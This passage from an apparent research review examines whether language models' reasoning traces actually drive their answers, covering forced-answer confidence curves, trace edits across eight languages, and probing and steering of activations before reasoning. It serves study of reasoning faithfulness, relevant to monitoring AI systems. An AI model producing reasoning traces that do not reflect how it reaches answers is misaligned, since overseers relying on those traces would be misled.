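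The comparison is uneven because in the first condition the model could still read all its original working up to the jump, whereas in the second it had no undamaged copy of anything. The sentence at the jump may also contain the answer itself, so changing a number there could simply change what the model copies. Changing half the numbers after the jump made the model abandon its answer in 28% of runs, so that text has some effect, at least when badly corrupted. Scalena and colleagues caution against treating it as useless.

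### What stopping a trace measures

Nobody rewrites the trace to obtain these curves, but cutting it short is an intervention all the same. Scalena and colleagues describe the text that they append to force an answer as "itself a soft intervention", because it pushes the model to commit when it might have gone on deliberating. Each increment of the curve is

$$c_i-c_{i-1}=P(a\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_i,\text{stop})-P(a\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},\text{stop}).$$

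It compares stopping after step $i$ with stopping just before it. To find out whether the content of the step matters, an experimenter would need to put another step $s_i'$ in its place and let the model go on in both cases:

$$P(a\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},s_i,\text{go on})-P(a\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},s_i',\text{go on}).$$

The two measures can differ a lot. In the television example, the forced probability of D was 0.35 just before the multiplication. If the model could have kept writing, it would presumably have done the multiplication and chosen D in perhaps 97 runs out of 100. A curve based on completed runs would then be nearly flat, even if the model finds the answer by writing out the multiplication, because it was going to write it anyway. The forced curve jumps at the same place because a model stopped before the multiplication can't do it.

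Models also sometimes keep reasoning after their trace has been closed for them. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that closes the reasoning into the traces of four models and let them write their answers freely. Under one of their two rules for choosing the cut, a trace normally ended once a trial answer had reached 95% confidence. QwQ-32B went on reasoning and later wrote a second closing marker in 34% of cases, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did so in 16%. The rate was about 1% to 2% for Qwen3-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. No model did this when it had closed the trace itself. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on mathematics, the rate reached about 40% when the cut had removed more than 90% of the trace.

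Some of this extra reasoning improved the answers. Koh and colleagues suppressed it by making the model give more weight to the inserted marker while writing the answer. Among the 99 mathematics problems on which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had resumed reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Accuracy on the other problems in the same set rose by about 3 points, so the suppression was probably not harmful in itself. Nearly all of the resumed traces had been cut because the model was already highly confident when forced to give a trial answer. Such confidence is therefore poor evidence that further reasoning would not help.

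### Are distilled models more reliant, or worse at answering on the spot?

Distilled models learned from examples with a long trace before every answer. Being asked to answer with no trace, or after half of one, may be so unfamiliar to them that the forced answer doesn't reflect what they could work out or recall. This seems to happen on some datasets, judging by the accuracies that Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured before and after the trace. The table gives these accuracies for three models of the same size.

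| Accuracy without trace → with trace | CSQA | LSAT reading comprehension | LSAT analytical puzzles | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 87% → 86% | 87% → 82% | 34% → 36% | 36% → 47% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 84% → 87% | 85% → 90% | 40% → 93% | 40% → 64% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 19% → 86% | 86% → 86% | 37% → 80% | 38% → 61% |

Without a trace, the distilled model scored no better on CSQA than the 20% expected from guessing among five options, while an instruction-tuned model from the same family scored 87%. With a trace, the distilled model only matched the instruction-tuned one. It is unlikely to have needed a trace to work out commonsense facts that a related model can recall. It could also answer reading-comprehension questions without a trace, so its failure on CSQA was probably due to the form of the request.

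This affects the headline figure, because a letter drawn at random from five differs from the final answer 80% of the time. A model whose first answers are close to random will therefore appear to change its answer very often. The trace does matter to such a model in one sense, since the model answers badly without it. But the model may only need to write some reasoning before it answers, regardless of the particular content.

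The formula for $c_i$ can hide the problem because it divides by the total probability of the option letters alone. Suppose the model gives 99.9% of its probability to a word that would start more reasoning, such as "Okay". The formula rescales the remaining 0.1% to 100%, so accidental differences between the letters decide the forced answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models started from much flatter distributions over the options. On CSQA, these models' uncertainty averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for instruction-tuned models and 0.13 for reasoning models. The researchers interpret this as reasoning from a position of greater uncertainty, but the distributions would look the same if the models were about to write something other than a letter.

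Boppana and colleagues saw a related discrepancy in distilled models answering general-knowledge questions. A probe on the activations predicted the final answer better as the trace went on, while the accuracy of forced answers barely changed for much of the trace. They suggest that the forcing prompt may cause the discrepancy, because the model would not have produced that text itself.

The tendency to resume reasoning is not specific to distilled models, however. When Koh and colleagues tested models with an empty trace, QwQ-32B resumed in 60% of cases. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B never did, though its answers were nearly twice as long as after a full trace and may have contained the missing working. Yet QwQ-32B gave good immediate answers on CSQA when Lewis-Lim and colleagues read its scores for the option letters, so how a model behaves after a forced stop evidently depends on how the experimenter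 asks for the answer. Koh and colleagues also reduced resumption in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 16% to 0.1% by adding a phrase that announced the answer before the closing marker.

Some of the distilled models' reliance on the trace is surely real. On the LSAT's analytical puzzles, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from about the same score as the other two models and gained 43 points, and on GPQA it gained about as much as QwQ-32B. Questions like these cannot explain most of the gap between 65% and 24%, because the reasoning models also changed many of their answers on them.

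The same difficulty weakens the finding that a small model's confidence in a cued option rose even though its traces didn't mention the cue. The model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 20% on CSQA without a trace, so the answers it was forced to give before the first step carried almost no information. The cue could have determined the answer from the start without showing up in those early answers. The confidence curves also looked much the same when the trace did mention the cue.

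### Cutting just before and just after a jump

If a jump in confidence marks a computation the model still needs, cutting the trace there should make the model's answer worse. Li and colleagues tested this prediction on eight models and seven benchmarks. They looked for sharp shifts in logit-lens probability between steps, before the text stated the answer, and kept 410 questions on which their software flagged no other mismatch between trace and activations. For each question, they cut the trace at the start of the largest jump, asked for the answer, and compared the result with those from cuts elsewhere in the same trace.

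The prediction failed. Cutting at the jump gave a correct answer 4.6 percentage points more often than cutting one or two steps away (95% interval 1.0 to 8.5), and 16.1 points more often than cutting at a random step. The comparison with random steps is weak evidence, since a random cut often falls before the model has done much work. The comparison with nearby steps is fairer because the two cuts leave almost the same amount of text.

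Li and colleagues then moved the cut to just after the jump. Both positions were available for 73 questions. The results below are differences from a cut one or two steps away.

| Position of the cut | Difference in correct answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the jump | −2.7 points | 0.60 |
| Just after the jump | +13.7 points | 0.011 |
| After minus before | +16.4 points | 0.027 |

They now interpret a jump as the moment when the answer becomes fixed. On this account, the model can derive the answer again from the text before the jump, so a cut after the jump removes only redundant text.

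The results support the claim about redundant text better than the claim that the earlier text is enough. If the model could reliably recover the answer from the text before the jump, it should hardly matter where the trace is cut, but the later cut did better by 16.4 points. The simplest explanation is that the step at the jump contributes something the model often can't replace when it has to answer immediately. That step might be a calculation, or just a sentence that makes the conclusion easy to see.

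The sample is also small. On 73 questions, 16.4 points is a net difference of 12 answers, and the result for the cut before the jump was slightly negative here but positive among the 410. Those 410 questions were a small and unusual part of a pool of about 12,000, because the software flagged other mismatches in most traces with a jump. Every comparison is between one cut and another, so none measures how the model would have answered if the trace had contained a different step at the jump and the model had been free to continue.

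## Confidence and edit tests compared across eight languages

Confidence curves and edits usually come from separate experiments, so it is hard to know whether they would identify the same answers as dependent on the trace. Resck and colleagues measured both on the same answers. They recorded a model's confidence in its answer after the full trace, then edited the trace and recorded how far that confidence fell. They repeated this in eight languages that differ widely in resource level, the amount of text available for a model to learn from.

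The study tests the Reliance Hypothesis, which holds that a model depends more on its trace when it cannot recall the answer. A model that knows a fact in English can ignore a mistake in its reasoning about that fact, but the same model may not know the fact in Yoruba and would then have only its reasoning to rely on. If the hypothesis is right, a language's resource level should matter much more for knowledge questions than for mathematics and logic, where the model has to work out the answer in every language.

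### The questions, the edits and the measures

The 1,347 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and its professional translations, so they were the same in every language. Four subjects mainly test knowledge (clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts), and the other four mainly test reasoning (high-school mathematics, college mathematics, abstract algebra and formal logic). Resource level is the base-10 logarithm of a language's token count in a large web corpus. It falls from 12.45 for English, through Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, to 4.63 for Yoruba. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters.

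Resck and colleagues adapted four edits from Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments. One keeps only the first third of the trace, and another replaces every character with a dot. In the "one-word mistake", a second model swaps a word for its antonym and leaves the rest of the trace unchanged. In the last edit, the second model paraphrases the first three quarters of the trace and the original model writes the remainder. The paraphrases altered the traces a good deal and changed the answer in 16% of cases, compared with 8% for the one-word mistake, so Resck and colleagues treat paraphrasing as another way of damaging a trace.

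Let $z$ be the probability of the model's answer after its own trace and $z'$ the probability of the same answer after the edited one. Two of the measures are

$$\Delta p=z-z',\qquad \Delta\log p=\log z-\log z'.$$

The third measure records whether the answer changes. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, $\Delta p$ is 0.39 and $\Delta\log p$ is 0.50. If it falls to 0.0001, $\Delta p$ is 0.99 and $\Delta\log p$ is 9.2. The study relies mainly on $\Delta\log p$, because $\Delta p$ can never exceed $z$, which tends to be lower in low-resource languages. However, a few answers whose probability collapses can dominate an average of $\Delta\log p$.

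All three measures use the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. Earlier work on mathematics measured accuracy instead, so its results also depend on how many problems the model can solve. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut the traces of distilled models at every tenth of their length and averaged the accuracy over all the cuts. For the largest model, the average on school problems was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili, which they interpret as heavier reliance on the full trace in Swahili. But the average would also be lower if the model solved fewer Swahili problems even with the full trace. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that damaging the traces of distilled models had little effect in Swahili and Telugu, largely because accuracy in those languages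 was already low.

### More answers move, but not by more

On knowledge questions, the one-word mistake lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba ones. The threshold is low, as it counts any fall of more than about 1% of the starting probability ($\Delta\log p > 0.01$). Far fewer answers changed. On world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the share that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

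To estimate the trend over all eight languages, Resck and colleagues fitted the regression

$$\bar y_{ms\ell}=\alpha_m+\gamma_s+\beta\,\mathrm{RL}_\ell+\varepsilon_{ms\ell},$$

where $\bar y_{ms\ell}$ is the average reliance of model $m$ on subject $s$ in language $\ell$, and $\mathrm{RL}_\ell$ is the resource level. The terms $\alpha_m$ and $\gamma_s$ give each model and each subject its own baseline. The slope $\beta$ is the change in reliance when a language has ten times as much text, so a negative slope means that reliance rises as text becomes scarcer.

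| Edit | Slope, knowledge questions | Slope, reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Replace with dots | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| One-word mistake | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

On knowledge questions, the slope is significantly negative for every edit except cutting the trace to its first third. On reasoning questions, no slope is significantly negative, and cutting the trace affects answers more in high-resource languages. The two kinds of question differ significantly for three of the four edits.

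Comparing individual questions shows the same contrast. The comparison covers questions that a model answered in the required form in both English and Yoruba. On knowledge questions, the one-word mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

Average reliance can rise because more answers depend on the trace or because each dependent answer depends on it more strongly. The study separates these with a product:

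$$E[\Delta\log p]\approx P(\Delta\log p>0.01)\times E[\Delta\log p\mid \Delta\log p>0.01].$$

The first factor is the rate and the second is the magnitude. On knowledge questions, the rate rises by 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold reduction in text, while the magnitude shows no significant trend. This fits the hypothesis, since a shortage of knowledge should determine which answers the model can recall.

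Average reliance on reasoning questions is flat because the rate and the magnitude change in opposite directions. The rate rises by 2.1 points per tenfold reduction, or about 16 points from English to Yoruba, while the magnitude falls enough to cancel the rise. The edit therefore affected more answers to reasoning questions in low-resource languages.

### Testing confidence as the route

Under the hypothesis, a model should also be less confident in lower-resource languages, because it has learned less about them, and lower confidence should make it rely more on its trace. Confidence would then be a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives diet as an example, since poverty may affect heart disease partly through diet.

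The traditional test uses two regressions. One predicts the outcome from the cause alone and gives a slope $\beta_1$. The other adds the proposed mediator and gives a new slope $\beta_2$ for the same cause. If the cause works through the mediator, the slope should shrink, and the attenuation is the share that disappears:

$$\frac{\beta_1-\beta_2}{\beta_1}.$$

For the one-word mistake on knowledge questions, Resck and colleagues found a slope of −0.42 with all variables on a common scale. Adding the probability of the final answer shrank the slope by 87%, to about −0.05. Adding the logarithm of that probability instead shrank it by 70%, and adding measures of confidence over the whole trace shrank it by at most 5%.

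These figures do not establish that confidence mediates the effect. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) points out that mediation and confounding are statistically identical, and only reasoning about the causes can tell them apart. A slope would also shrink if confidence had no influence on reliance and merely reflected how much the model knows in a language. Schuler and colleagues note that the mediator is still open to confounding even when experimenters randomise the cause, and here neither was randomised.

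The 87% also depends on the choice of outcome and confidence measure. The same test gives 17% with $\Delta p$ as the outcome and −31% with answer changes, where the negative value means that the slope grew when confidence entered the regression. Even with $\Delta\log p$, other measures of final-answer confidence don't reproduce the result. The probability of the most likely token, for example, gives −12%. The software always picked the most likely token, so this measure and the original one should be equal for a one-letter answer. They can differ for answers of several tokens, because one multiplies the token probabilities and the other averages them. A minority of long answers may therefore account for much of the 87%. The −31% for answer changes, which covers only single-token answers, is consistent with this explanation.

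Resck and colleagues don't rely much on the size of the attenuation either, because confidence and resource level rise so closely together across the eight languages that a regression can barely separate their effects. They rely instead on the contrast between confidence in the answer and confidence over the trace, which appeared in the expected direction for 11 of 13 significant slopes. They also rule out confidence as the explanation for the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions, because final-answer confidence rises with resource level at nearly the same rate on both.

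### A correlation that disappears within each language

On knowledge questions, average confidence and average reliance under the one-word mistake correlate at $r=-0.97$ across the eight languages. Within a language, the correlation between an answer's confidence and its reliance averages −0.01.

This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into groups makes an association appear, disappear or reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes an association that disappears within groups as typical of two variables with a common cause. For example, people who sleep in their clothes often wake with a headache, but the link vanishes among people who drank the same amount the night before. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of a reversal, in which faster people tend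 to be more accurate on mental tests, although each person makes more errors when hurrying.

An invented example with two languages shows how this can happen. The model has learned much less in language L than in language H, so low confidence is more common in L and more answers depend on the trace. Within each language, confidence and dependence are unrelated.

| Language | Confidence | Answers | Answers moved by an edit | Share moved |
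|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (high-resource) | high | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| H (high-resource) | low | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| L (low-resource) | high | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| L (low-resource) | low | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Both together | high | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Both together | low | 100 | 33 | 33% |

In the pooled data, low-confidence answers are nearly three times as likely as high-confidence ones to change when the trace is edited, but only because a larger share of them come from language L. Within either language, choosing low-confidence answers does not help find the ones that used the trace.

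Averaging removes the noise of individual answers and so strengthens correlations, which accounts for some of the difference between −0.97 and −0.01. The slopes are a fairer comparison. Between languages, a fall of 0.1 in average log-probability goes with a rise of 1.0 in average reliance, while within languages the slope is about zero. The pattern was similar across 216 combinations of edit, reliance measure, confidence measure and question type, where the average strength of the correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

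Resck and colleagues argue that a cause acting on whole languages should produce this pattern. But the pattern fits poorly with their hypothesis, which concerns knowledge of the particular fact in question. A model presumably knows some facts in Yoruba and not others, so its reliance on the trace should vary between Yoruba questions, and confidence should vary with it if confidence measures recall. It probably doesn't measure recall very well, because it is measured after the full trace, when a model that worked out the answer may be as sure as one that remembered it. The forced answer before the first step, which starts a confidence trajectory, would better measure what the model can recall.

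Mathematical coupling could also hide a weak negative correlation within languages, because the starting log-probability is both the measure of confidence and a term in $\Delta\log p$. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) lists such coupling among the main difficulties in relating a starting value to a later change. Here it pushes the correlation upwards, because an answer that happens to start higher has further to fall, so it cannot explain the strong negative correlation between languages.

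### Which results weaken under stricter checks

Resck and colleagues repeated the regression for the one-word mistake with four added controls and on four smaller datasets. In the table, "n.s." means "not statistically significant".

| Check | Slope, knowledge questions | Difference from reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Compare each question with itself across languages | −0.14 | −0.11 |
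| Control for trace length | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Control for how much the edit changed | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Control for confidence in the answer | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Correct answers only | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Edits that changed a single word only | −0.10 | −0.08 (n.s.) |
| Only averages over at least 30 answers | −0.08 | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| Gemma and Qwen only | −0.06 | −0.06 (n.s.) |

Controlling for confidence by comparing answers with similar log-probabilities hardly changes the slope. This fits the absence of a relation within languages and makes it seem even more likely that the 87% attenuation comes from the averages rather than from individual answers.

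The second model made the edits less reliably in some languages. It followed the instruction to change a single word in 67% of English traces but only about half of Bengali and Swahili ones, and sometimes rewrote or truncated the trace instead. In Swahili, the most heavily edited tenth of traces had a similarity to the original of 0.26 or less, where 1 means identical. Larger edits change more answers, and the slope on knowledge questions halves when the regression controls for edit size. Replacing the trace with dots avoids this problem because it needs no second model. With this edit, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions stayed significant in 19 of 21 checks, but the slope on knowledge questions shrinks from −0.15 to −0.01 when the analysis uses $\Delta\log p$ and only Gemma and Qwen.

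The rate can understate the effect of edits when confidence is already near its ceiling. In English, 93% of answers had a probability above 0.99, compared with 63% in Yoruba. If an edit cuts the odds on an answer to a third, an answer at 0.9999 drops to 0.9997 and doesn't count as moved, while one at 0.93 drops to 0.82 and does. Edits with the same effect on the odds would therefore count as moving answers more often in Yoruba, even if the models used their traces equally in both languages. But if this were the main reason for the higher rate in low-resource languages, less confident answers within a language should also have moved more, and they mostly did not. Answer changes, which require a much larger shift, were also more common in low-resource languages.

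The analysis included only valid outputs, in which the model wrote both a trace and an answer in the required form. The valid share fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba. By coincidence, 35% is also the share of valid Yoruba answers that moved. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that such selection can distort associations as well as averages. The valid Yoruba outputs may come from questions that the models understood unusually well, or from ones where they happened to follow the format.

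A rough calculation suggests that selection alone did not create the rise in the rate. Suppose that none of the missing Yoruba answers would have changed but all of the missing English ones would have. The rate over all questions would then be about 12% in Yoruba (35% of the 35% with valid answers), still higher than about 7% in English. This assumes that knowledge questions had the same share of valid answers as the full set.

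Selection bias is a more serious concern for the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions. The regression weights each average equally, however few answers it includes, and Aya produced valid outputs for only 4% of Yoruba questions. The gap is also larger in models with fewer valid Yoruba outputs. Each model's gap below is the difference between its correlations of reliance with resource level for the two question types, averaged over the four edits.

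| Model | Valid outputs in Yoruba | Gap between knowledge and reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Aya | 4% | −0.56 |
| Llama | 13% | −0.37 |
| Gemma | 53% | −0.21 |
| Qwen | 69% | −0.09 |

Four models are too few to prove a connection, but the model with the most complete data, Qwen, had no rise in reliance for knowledge questions by this measure (correlation 0.04). Gemma's reliance rose for knowledge questions (−0.51), but also for reasoning questions (−0.31).

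Asking more questions cannot make up for having only eight languages. Resck and colleagues allow for this in their significance tests by assigning the eight resource levels to the languages in all 40,320 possible ways and counting how often a slope as extreme as the real one appears. But six of the languages lie within 2.5 orders of magnitude of each other, so most of the spread comes from Swahili and Yoruba, which also have the fewest valid outputs. Differences in script, language family or tokenization could contribute to the trend. A feature that affected both kinds of question equally could not produce the gap between them, so Resck and colleagues put more weight on the gap than on either slope. But the gap is also the result that loses significance when the analysis leaves out the multi-word edits, the averages over few answers, or Aya and Llama.

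## Reading the answer from the model's activations before it reasons

Forcing a model to answer before its first reasoning step shows what it outputs when interrupted, which may differ from what it has already computed. A probe avoids the interruption by predicting the answer from the model's activations. Researchers can apply it at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes any of its trace.

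### What a successful probe shows

The activations at one token and one layer form a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum,

$$s=w\cdot h+b,$$

and predicts "yes" if $s$ is positive and "no" otherwise. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on some questions and test the probe on others. Even if it predicts well, the rest of the model may ignore the information that it extracts.

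*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and whose three internal units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the middle unit. A probe can recover $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit never changes the output.

Something similar may happen in language models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model adding numbers of two to six digits. Probes at the end of the prompt were 71% to 74% accurate at predicting whether a column would receive a carry, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common outcome. Dalton then shifted the activations along the probe's direction to the value typical of the opposite carry. These shifts favoured the answer with the opposite carry no more than equally large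 shifts in random directions did. Each shift covered only one token and one layer, so the model may still use carry information stored elsewhere.

A probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting something other than an answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found in *No Answer Needed* that probes on the question alone can predict whether the model's answer will be correct. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that such probes can also predict how hard humans find a question. If a model tends to say "no" when a question is hard, a probe for difficulty will partly predict its answers.

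Another possibility is a default guess that the model never acts on. Suppose, with invented figures, that the guess is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and that the trace independently leads to the right answer on 95%. Even if the final answer comes entirely from the trace, it will match the guess in

$$0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.05=86\%$$

of cases. The question is a common cause of both.

A model's activations are computed from the text, so a probe should also beat a classifier that sees only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that decides whether to act or abstain. It reports the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The probe's AUC was 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the trace, about the same as the text classifier's 0.63, and reached 0.98 only at the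 end.

### Answers that a probe can predict before the trace

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of some objects. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon.

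Their probe direction is the difference between the average activations for the two final answers,

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}},$$

computed from 500 questions and tested on another 500. They randomised which option letter meant "yes", so the probe had to predict the meaning of the answer and not just a letter. The table gives the range over the five models, together with results from two text tests.

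| Task | AUC of the probe | Accuracy gained by writing a trace | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to +12 points | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to +3 points | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 points | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 points | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

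The near-perfect scores on the first two tasks are strong evidence that activations from before the trace predict the answer. Gemma 2 2B got only 81% of the social questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.996. The probe must have predicted many of the model's mistakes, which a signal for the correct answer alone couldn't do. The models also sampled their traces at random, so if the answer had often depended on which trace a model wrote, no signal from before the trace could have predicted it so well.

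Being able to read the answer from the activations before the model reasons doesn't rule out that the answer comes from the trace. In one question, a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone. The activations at the colon before the trace may encode this mismatch, and the model may then point it out in every trace and take its answer from that sentence.

Cox and colleagues attribute the lower scores on logical deduction to the models working out the answer during the trace. That fits the comparison between tasks, but the models' results on this task show the opposite pattern. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its trace (24 points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Gemma 2 2B's answers may have been hard to predict because they were inconsistent.

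### Removing the trace and replacing it

For the text tests, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers for each model and task. In one test, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis and asked the model for its answer. This changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on the sport task, where 52% of answers changed for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In the other test, GPT-5 made small changes to the trace so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On the anachronism task, this changed more than half of the answers for every model.

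Let $Y_{\text{own}}$, $Y_{\text{none}}$ and $Y_{\text{wrong}}$ be the answers a model gives to the same question with its own trace, no trace and the wrong trace. The trace is dispensable if $Y_{\text{none}}=Y_{\text{own}}$, and the wrong trace overrides the answer if $Y_{\text{wrong}}\neq Y_{\text{own}}$. Neither property implies the other. A model that can spot an anachronism without a trace may still miss it when given a trace with the opposite conclusion, and a model that needs some reasoning to answer well may still reject false reasoning. On sport, removing the trace changed twice as many of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers as the wrong trace did.

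The removal test shows that the model mostly didn't need the trace to reach its final answer. Cox and colleagues go further and conclude that the answer mostly doesn't depend on the trace, but on the anachronism task a different trace often changed the answer. This dependence may seldom matter in ordinary runs, because a model whose answers are so predictable from the question would rarely write a trace that argues for the opposite answer.

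The removal results also depend on how the experimenters remove the trace. For Qwen 2.5 3B on logical deduction, replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed none of the 50 answers. But accuracy fell from 83% with a trace to 72% when the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning. For that prompt, the experimenters also removed the reasoning from the worked examples, but they kept it in the examples for the ellipsis test. They suggest that the examples with reasoning made the ellipsis test easier.

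A model can be less accurate when it answers partway through a trace than when it answers with no trace. Dalton tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 addition problems at two stages of training. With no trace, it solved 98% at one stage and 99% at the other. When it had to answer after reading two thirds of a trace, it solved only 17% to 22%. A wrong answer forced partway through a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't have answered correctly at the start.

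### Steering along the probe direction

To find out whether the probe direction affects answers, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote:

$$\tilde h_t=h_t+\alpha w\quad\text{for every token } t \text{ after the prompt.}$$

This is called steering. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a null control, they added vectors of the same length in random directions at right angles to $w$.

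Steering along the probe direction changed more answers than steering with random vectors did for every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, mainly because the random vectors affected them less. The abstract of a workshop version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that steering changed over 50% of answers. That figure is hard to interpret without the random-vector control, because a model that was guessing on yes-or-no questions would also change about half of its answers. The effect of the random vectors did level off at around that rate.

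Steering can show that the model had settled on an answer before the trace only if it affects the final answer solely by changing that earlier one. This experiment can't meet that exclusion condition. The steering starts after the colon, so it doesn't change the activations that the probe used, and it continues through the tokens of the answer. It could therefore change the answer by pushing the model directly towards the word "yes", by changing the trace that the model then follows, or by disrupting its reasoning in general.

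The steered traces suggest that all three happen. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check whether each trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. They reclassified a random sample of 200 cases in which steering had produced a wrong answer, to see how consistent the labels were. These were the original labels in that sample:

| Premises | Conclusion | Cases |
|---|---|---|
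| at least one false | follows | 47 |
| all true | does not follow | 40 |
| at least one false | does not follow | 108 |
| all true | follows | 5 |

The 40 cases with true premises suggest that steering affected the answer directly. In one, the model states in its trace that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejects the statement that they are. In the 47 cases with a false premise and a valid conclusion, steering could equally have acted through the trace. For example, a steered model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable premise takes intact reasoning, which counts against general disruption. But the largest group has neither true premises nor a valid conclusion, and its share grew with stronger steering. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that steering may directly bias which answer token the model chooses,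 and they leave open whether it changes an earlier commitment at all.

A study of a different decision gives some idea of how much the trace contributes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a weather service, with an AUC above 0.9 before the trace began. Some prompts listed no tools, so part of this success may come from detecting whether any were available. The researchers then steered Qwen3-4B on two benchmarks, with its trace switched on and off. At the strongest setting, these shares of decisions changed:

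| Benchmark and direction | With a trace | Without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from calling a tool | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, towards calling a tool | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, away from calling a tool | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL, towards calling a tool | 53% | 27% |

Steering worked better when the model wrote a trace, which we would expect if part of the effect went through the trace. But the comparison is confounded, because a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on. General disruption is a less likely explanation here than in the yes-or-no experiments, because a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. That vector is a stricter control than a random direction because the model presumably uses it for something.

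Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. They speculate that reasoning models depend more on their traces. The steering method may also have been unsuitable for this model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because its architecture needs a different technique.

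### Arithmetic answers that appear only during the trace

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used problems that recalling facts doesn't help solve. In a typical problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model must find A. In its trace, the model copies the equations, calculates that B = 5, substitutes it and gets A = 6. The experimenters trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others with different sums.

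In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the trace predicted the value of A with 18% accuracy, and the best probe during the trace predicted it with 100% accuracy. For B, which takes only one addition to compute, accuracy was 51% before the trace and 100% during it. Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, accuracy for A was 18% to 26% before the trace and at least 93% during it. Five of the nine models had exactly 17.8% accuracy before the trace, which is probably the share of the most common digit. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer as they write, and their activation patching experiments also support this conclusion.

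They see no conflict with the earlier results, because the questions that models seem to answer before the trace mostly need factual or common knowledge. Cox and colleagues' probes also did worse on logical deduction, which needs several steps.

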